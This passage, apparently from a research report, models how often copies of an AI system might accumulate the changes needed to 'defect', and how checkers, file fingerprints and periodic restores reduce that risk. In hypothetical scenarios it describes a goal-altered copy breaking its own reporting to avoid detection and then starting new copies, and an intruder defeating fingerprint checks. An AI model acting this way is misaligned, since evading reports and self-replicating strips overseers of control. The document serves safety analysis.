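The δ in the formulas applies to intermediates, and researchers have hardly measured how often anyone detects those. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who used mixtures of good and bad data. When only 5 per cent of the data was bad, the feature linked to dubious characters was already clearly more active, although behaviour tests still showed 0 per cent misalignment. Checking only the answers would have given these models a δ of about zero, whereas monitoring the feature could have flagged them.

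However, Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. When they searched using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the relevant features were still among the 100 that had risen most, but someone would have had to work out which ones mattered. Their models also had only a weak form of a single change. Nobody appears to have measured how often an audit catches a copy that has one complete change out of several, such as a copy whose reporting is broken but whose shared goal is intact.

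The gap matters mainly for copies that keep learning, because they normally differ from the original, so comparing files cannot settle the question.

### Whether a model can copy itself

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests of how well AI agents can replicate on their own. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a test of the whole process, in which a system in an isolated environment must plan how to copy itself to another machine and then do it, and the copy must work as well as the original. Such evaluations measure whether a model can copy itself, but not s, which also depends on the machines and permissions a defector can get.

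Hintze's results show how much the method of copying matters for s. Five of nine leading models, given only a description of the test environment, wrote a program that trains a tiny new model to reproduce the same program. Passing on a real model's knowledge by teaching is much harder. Training a copy of Qwen3-0.6B on two billion tokens (word fragments) of its parent's output took about two days on a data-centre chip, and the copy recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Any lineage that copied its files would spread faster than one that relied on teaching.

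The ability to self-copy may affect K more than s. If every unaltered copy in the three-step example can already start new copies and refrains only because of its goal, gaining that ability is no longer a step, and K falls from three to two.

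## Expected numbers of defections in populations of AI copies

How many steps are enough to prevent a defection depends on C, the total number of copy events. If every intermediate has a substantial cost δ, a lineage of intermediates makes about 1/δ copies on average, so the expected number of copies that complete the set is about

C · μ · (μ/δ)^(K−1).

Multiplying by s gives the number whose lineages survive drift and spread.

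The results below are this report's own calculations from hypothetical inputs. They show how the risk changes with each input, but not how large it is for any real system.

### How many copies there could be

The largest published population figures come from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in *How big is the cosmic endowment*. Bostrom imagines probes that travel at half the speed of light and build more probes where they land. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. That gives at least 10³⁵ human lives. If the minds are instead digital and run on computers that use most of their stars' energy, the figure is at least 10⁵⁸.

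Newberry (2021) points out in *How many lives does the future hold?* that these are numbers of lives that could exist. He estimates the expected number at about 10³⁰, after allowing for the chances that humanity stays on Earth or settles the solar system, the Milky Way or more distant galaxies. A future spent entirely on Earth would hold at least 10¹⁴ lives.

The number of copy events could differ greatly from the number of lives, though. Bostrom counts a century as one life. A digital mind that runs for a billion years makes up ten million lives but needs only one copy event, whereas a system that starts a fresh copy every hour needs about 880,000 copy events to fill one life. So 10⁵⁸ lives could mean from about 10⁵¹ to 10⁶⁴ copy events. A commenter under the reprinted passage makes a related objection, that digital minds may be so unlike people that a human life is the wrong unit for them.

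Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, count probes instead of lives. They calculate that the Sun's energy output over about six hours would be enough to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. Depending on the speed of the probes, there are between 116 million and 4.1 billion such galaxies, and reaching them would take between 231 million and 165 billion probes. If every galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, the fastest probes could reach about 10²¹ stars.

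The main example below uses C = 10⁴⁰. A billion copies at each of 10²¹ stars would make 10³⁰ copies. If each made one successor an hour, they would reach 10⁴⁰ copy events in 10¹⁰ generations, or a little over a million years. At the same rate, a company with a billion copies would make about 9 × 10¹² copy events a year.

### How many steps are enough

The example also sets μ to 10⁻¹⁵, far below the 10⁻⁸ used earlier, to represent copying with very good error correction. The next table gives the expected number of complete sets for δ = 1, its maximum, and for δ = 10⁻³.

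| Steps K | Complete sets if δ = 1 | Complete sets if δ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ |

The large expected numbers assume that someone contains each defector and the population then continues as before. With two steps, the first complete set would appear within about a generation, since 10³⁰ copy events at a time are enough for one of them to produce a copy with both changes. With three steps and a selective disadvantage of 10⁻³, one would appear about every billion generations (roughly 110,000 years), and if s is 0.1, about one complete set would spread in the whole history. An expected number below one is also an upper limit on the chance that a complete set ever appears.

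Setting the formula equal to one and solving for K gives

K = 1 + ln(Cμ) / ln(δ/μ),

rounded up to a whole number. This is the smallest number of steps that keeps the expected number of complete sets at one or below.

| Copy events C | μ = 10⁻¹⁵, δ = 1 | μ = 10⁻¹⁵, δ = 10⁻³ | μ = 10⁻⁸, δ = 1 | μ = 10⁻⁸, δ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10¹² (a billion copies for a year) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10³⁰ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
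| 10⁴⁰ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 10⁵⁸ | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The number of steps needed rises only with the logarithm of C. At μ = 10⁻¹⁵, going from Newberry's expected number of lives to Bostrom's possible number multiplies C by 10²⁸ and adds two steps. The enormous uncertainty about how many copies will exist therefore matters less here than the uncertainty about μ. In the bottom row, increasing μ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ raises the number of steps from five to eleven if the cost is 10⁻³.

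If a thousand different changes could each serve as the next step, the effective μ is 10⁻¹². With a selective disadvantage of 10⁻³, the expected number of complete four-step sets is then 10 instead of 10⁻¹¹. Requiring a fifth step lowers it to 10⁻⁸.

### Restores as a cost

Restoring copies every T generations has much the same effect as giving intermediates a fitness disadvantage of about 1/T, but the exact equivalent depends on how the operator restores the copies. If intermediates have no disadvantage and the operator restores every copy at the same moment, the number of intermediates climbs from zero to NμT between restores, so it averages NμT/2. The formula of Weissman and colleagues gives about Nμ/δ intermediates in a population with no restores and a disadvantage of δ, so a disadvantage of 2/T would produce the same average.

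If the changes have to come in one order, the equivalent cost for K steps is (K!)^(1/(K−1))/T, which is about 2.4/T for three steps and 3.3/T for five. Treating a restore as a cost of 1/T is therefore slightly too pessimistic when all the copies are restored together.

The figure of 1/T is exact for rolling restores, in which an operator replaces a random 1/T of the copies each generation. An altered lineage then loses members at a steady rate, but it can survive for much longer than T generations because some members are copied before they are replaced. Rolling restores avoid shutting down the whole service at once, but for the same number of replacements they lead to K! times as many complete sets of K steps as simultaneous restores. That is twice as many for two steps and 120 times as many for five.

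The effects of restores and checkers roughly add up. If a checker removes an extra one in a thousand intermediates per generation and the operator restores all copies every thousand generations, the two-step result is the same as for a checker working alone at 2.7 in a thousand. Simply adding the two effects would give three in a thousand. If one effect is much stronger, the other hardly matters. For example, restoring every million generations adds practically nothing to this checker, because few altered lineages would last that long.

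Restores have another advantage that δ doesn't include. Forethought notes that frequent resets let testers concentrate on short inputs, because a system never has time to receive a long one. The checker then has a smaller range of behaviour to cover and may cover it better.

### Long chains of copies and short ones

The expected number of defections also depends on the length of the chains of copies, as it did in the growing population described earlier. The next table assumes 10⁴⁰ copy events, a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, intermediates that no checker detects, changes in one fixed order and simultaneous restores.

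| How the copies are made | Complete sets, K = 3 | Complete sets, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy directly from the trusted original | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Copies of copies, restored every 1,000 generations | 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Copies of copies, restored every million generations | 2 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Copies of copies, never restored in 10¹⁰ generations | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁸ |

If every copy is made from the original, a copy can only get all K changes in a single copying event. The expected number of copies with all K changes is then C · μ^K, the same as when intermediates have a fitness of 0.

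A population that doubles each generation, as in the earlier example, reaches 10⁴⁰ copies in 133 generations. The average final copy is then about 66 copy events away from the original, and the expected number of final copies with three undetected changes is about one half.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan produces even shorter chains. It sends probes directly to every galaxy, and the probe that arrives launches others at almost every star there, so "two or three generations of replicators" are enough to reach nearly all of them. Many earlier studies of space settlement instead assumed short hops from star to star, with a front moving slowly outwards. Armstrong and Sandberg chose direct launches because they are faster than a zigzag course, and the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying galaxies out of reach.

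The expected number of defections depends strongly on how the probes are copied. Suppose that each of 10²¹ stars receives one probe, that a harmful change of goal needs two changes in a fixed order, and that no one checks the probes on the way. If each probe is three copy events from the first probe, the expected number with both changes is about 6 × 10⁻⁹. If the probes instead cross each galaxy in hops of five light years, a typical probe is about 10,000 copy events from the first, and the expected number is 0.05, about eight million times as many.

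A probe that must make hops could still avoid the long chain by building its successors from a stored file instead of from its running program. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the data for a probe's AI and blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams, so carrying several duplicates would add little mass. But the file at each star is a copy of the file at the previous star, so the files form a chain too. Majority votes among the duplicates would keep accidental errors in that chain extremely rare.

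Copies that have to learn on the job are harder to keep close to the original. For some of them, Forethought suggests experimenting to find the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a needed skill, then testing the result thoroughly. A company could keep a trusted version for each skill and start every worker from one of them, so that each worker would be two or three copy events from the original, however many workers the company had made. The scheme would not suit tasks that depend on months of accumulated experience.

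### Comparing files and testing behaviour

Comparing stored files catches any altered bit, even one that has no visible effect. Forethought observes that almost all AI systems run on discrete numbers, so two files are either identical or different, and the comparison needs no tolerance. A program can compute a short fingerprint of each file and compare it with the original's. If the fingerprint has 256 bits, the probability that a randomly altered file has the same fingerprint as the original is about 10⁻⁷⁷. Even if 10⁴⁰ copy events each altered the file, the expected number of altered files that passed would be about 10⁻³⁷.

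The expected number of complete sets of changes is much lower if the check compares new copies with the trusted original than if it compares them with their parents. Suppose that either check fails to run on one new copy in a million, at random, so that both catch the same share of new errors. If the check uses the trusted original, an altered copy that slips through once will almost certainly be unable to pass its alteration on, because its own copies have to pass the same check. With three steps and 10⁴⁰ copy events, the expected number of complete sets is about 10⁻¹¹, nearly all of them from copy events that brought all three changes at once and escaped the check. If the check uses the parent, an alteration that gets through once passes later checks, because each new copy matches its altered parent. Over 10¹⁰ generations without a restore, the expected number is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴, about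 seventeen million times higher.

File comparison doesn't help with copies that keep learning, so an operator has to test their behaviour, and these tests miss any change that has not yet affected behaviour. δ can be low even for changes the tests detect. The earlier example of auditing one copy in a thousand by ordinary chat had a δ of about 1/2,800, and four steps with that δ at every stage lead to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ complete sets.

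The result depends much more on changes that the tests cannot detect. In the four-step case, with δ = 10⁻³ at every stage, the expected number of complete sets is 10⁻¹¹. If one of the three kinds of intermediate passes every test, its lineages no longer shrink, and the factor of 1/δ, or a thousand copy events, is replaced by the time the lineage has left. That time averages five billion generations in a population that runs for 10¹⁰ generations without a restore. The expected number of complete sets then rises by a factor of five million, to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, although the other two kinds of intermediate are as easy to catch as before.

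Restoring all copies every 10,000 generations brings the expected number of defections back down to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With restores this frequent, which of the three intermediates is silent also makes little difference, because the large advantage of detecting copies early in the sequence comes from lineages that drift for a very long time, and restores remove those.

### One cause for several changes

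All of these numbers come from multiplying the rates of separate changes, which is correct only if the changes are independent. If a single cause brings the full set at once, with probability c per copy event, the expected number of complete sets over C copy events is at least C · c, however many steps the defection would otherwise take. With c = 10⁻³⁰ and C = 10⁴⁰, this minimum is 10¹⁰. When the intermediates have a selective disadvantage of 10⁻³, requiring a third change would reduce the expected number from 10¹³ to 10 if the changes were independent. With the single cause, it reduces the number only to about 10¹⁰, and requiring more changes reduces it no further.

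Memory chips give an everyday example. Servers often add eight check bits to each group of 64 bits to correct one wrong bit and detect two. At the flip rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day used earlier, and with daily correction, the probability that two independent flips hit a given 72-bit group is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ per day. But one particle striking a chip can flip several neighbouring cells. If one strike in a thousand flipped two bits in the same group, the probability of a double error would be about 10⁻¹² per day, roughly two million times higher. Squaring the single-bit rate would underestimate the failure rate by that factor.

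Chip designers deal with the problem by spreading the bits of each group across the chip, so that a strike damages only one bit in each of several groups and the check bits can repair them all. The equivalent for AI copies would be to keep the steps of a defection physically and organisationally separate. In the three-step example, separate teams using separate machines could handle the code that sends reports, the training that shapes the goal and the permission to start new copies. No single fault would then affect all three. This might be difficult for the goal and the reporting, because both may depend on the same weights in a neural network.

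Redundancy can protect against independent failures but not against an error that every copy shares. Armstrong and Sandberg would launch 40 of their fastest probes at each galaxy because most would hit dust on the way, and these collisions are independent. If the instructions that all 40 carry contained an error, every probe that arrived would have it.

Shared updates produce a different pattern. Suppose the operator of 10³⁰ copies sends all of them an update every thousand generations, and one update in a hundred million contains the full set of changes. In 10¹⁰ generations there would be ten million updates, so the chance of a bad one is about 10 per cent. The expected number of defecting copies is about 10²⁹, but there is a 90 per cent chance that no copy defects from this cause, and if any do, most likely all of them change at the same moment. An expected number above one therefore does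 not show that a defection is likely when one cause changes many copies together. In these cases the operator needs to know the number of updates, and K, N and δ hardly matter. Sending each update to a few copies first would help only if the change could be detected before the others received it.

The central body that decides what the copies' goal requires could also be a shared cause. Forethought discusses two arrangements. In one, AI systems in different places each keep their own understanding of the institution's goal. In the other, they refer difficult cases to a central interpreter and try to do what it wants. The second avoids a gradual divergence that could end in conflict, but it creates a single point of failure. Forethought suggests having several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts. This would lower c only to the extent that the interpreters have different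 flaws, and copies of one system share nearly all their flaws.

A faulty checker doesn't introduce any changes itself, but it removes the disadvantage of every intermediate at once. In the four-step case, the expected number of complete sets would rise from 10⁻¹¹ to 4 × 10⁸ if the checker never worked and nobody restored the copies for 10¹⁰ generations. Restoring all the copies at once every thousand generations would keep that number at 4 × 10⁻¹³, even without a checker. Restores and checkers are useful together partly because the same fault is unlikely to disable both, unless one program runs both.

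Nobody can measure c accurately enough for these calculations. If a billion copies ran for a year without a defection, the statistical rule applied earlier to Lenski's ancestral bacteria would put c below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10⁴⁰ copy events could still produce 3 × 10²⁷ defections. To keep the expected number below one, c would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and only an argument about how the system is built could support that claim. For a company with 9 × 10¹² copy events a year, c has to be below about 10⁻¹³, which people could at least begin to test by observing copies over a long period.

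### Changes that somebody makes on purpose

This arithmetic does not apply to an intruder, who can make all the needed changes together, probably in the trusted original. One success there reaches every copy, and every restore spreads it further. How often this happens depends on who wants to do it and how well the operator protects the original, much more than on the number of copy events. Forethought similarly concludes that when stored information is duplicated in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy all the duplicates.

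A fingerprint check also protects much less against an intruder than against an accident. The figure of 10⁻⁷⁷ applies to random alterations. An intruder who can replace both the file and the stored fingerprint will always pass the check, so the fingerprint has to be stored where someone with access to the files cannot change it.

In the three-step example, the later changes happen by chance, but a copy whose goal has already changed might cause them deliberately. It might understand that its reports will give it away, break them, and then look for a way to start more copies. The rates of the last two steps would no longer be 10⁻¹⁵ but would depend on how capable the copy is and how well the operator guards the reporting system and the scheduler.

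In 10⁴⁰ copy events, 10²⁵ copies would acquire the first change, a new goal. If one in a million of these made the remaining changes by itself, there would be about 10¹⁹ defections, instead of the 10 expected under the random model. The number would fall below one only if fewer than one in 10²⁵ succeeded. For a system that can plan, K is better defined as the number of accidental changes needed before the copy begins to pursue the others, and that may be one. The random model then gives a lower limit on the risk, useful mainly for systems that could not carry out such a plan or would have no reason to.

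### What a tenfold change in each quantity does

A single approximate formula combines the independent changes, the checker, rolling restores and a common cause:

C · [μ · (μ/(δ + 1/T))^(K−1) + c].

The last table starts from a population of 10³⁰ copies over 10¹⁰ generations, with μ = 10⁻¹⁵, δ = 10⁻³, T = 1,000, K = 3 and c = 10⁻⁴⁰. These values give 3.5 expected complete sets, 2.5 from independent changes and one from the common cause. Each row changes only one of these quantities. K changes by one step, because multiplying it by ten would mean little.

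| Quantity | Starting value | Complete sets if ten times larger | Complete sets if ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population size N | 10³⁰ | 35 | 0.35 |
| Per-step rate μ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2,500 | 1.0 |
| Cost δ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| Generations between restores T | 1,000 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| Common cause c | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 12.5 | 2.6 |
| Steps K (one more or one fewer) | 3 | 1.0 | 5 × 10¹² |

Better copying, a stronger checker, more frequent restores or a fourth required step would each reduce the expected number of defections to about one but no lower, because the common cause would still contribute one complete set of changes. Making the common cause ten times rarer would alone leave 2.6 expected defections. Doing this and adding a fourth step would reduce the number to 0.1.
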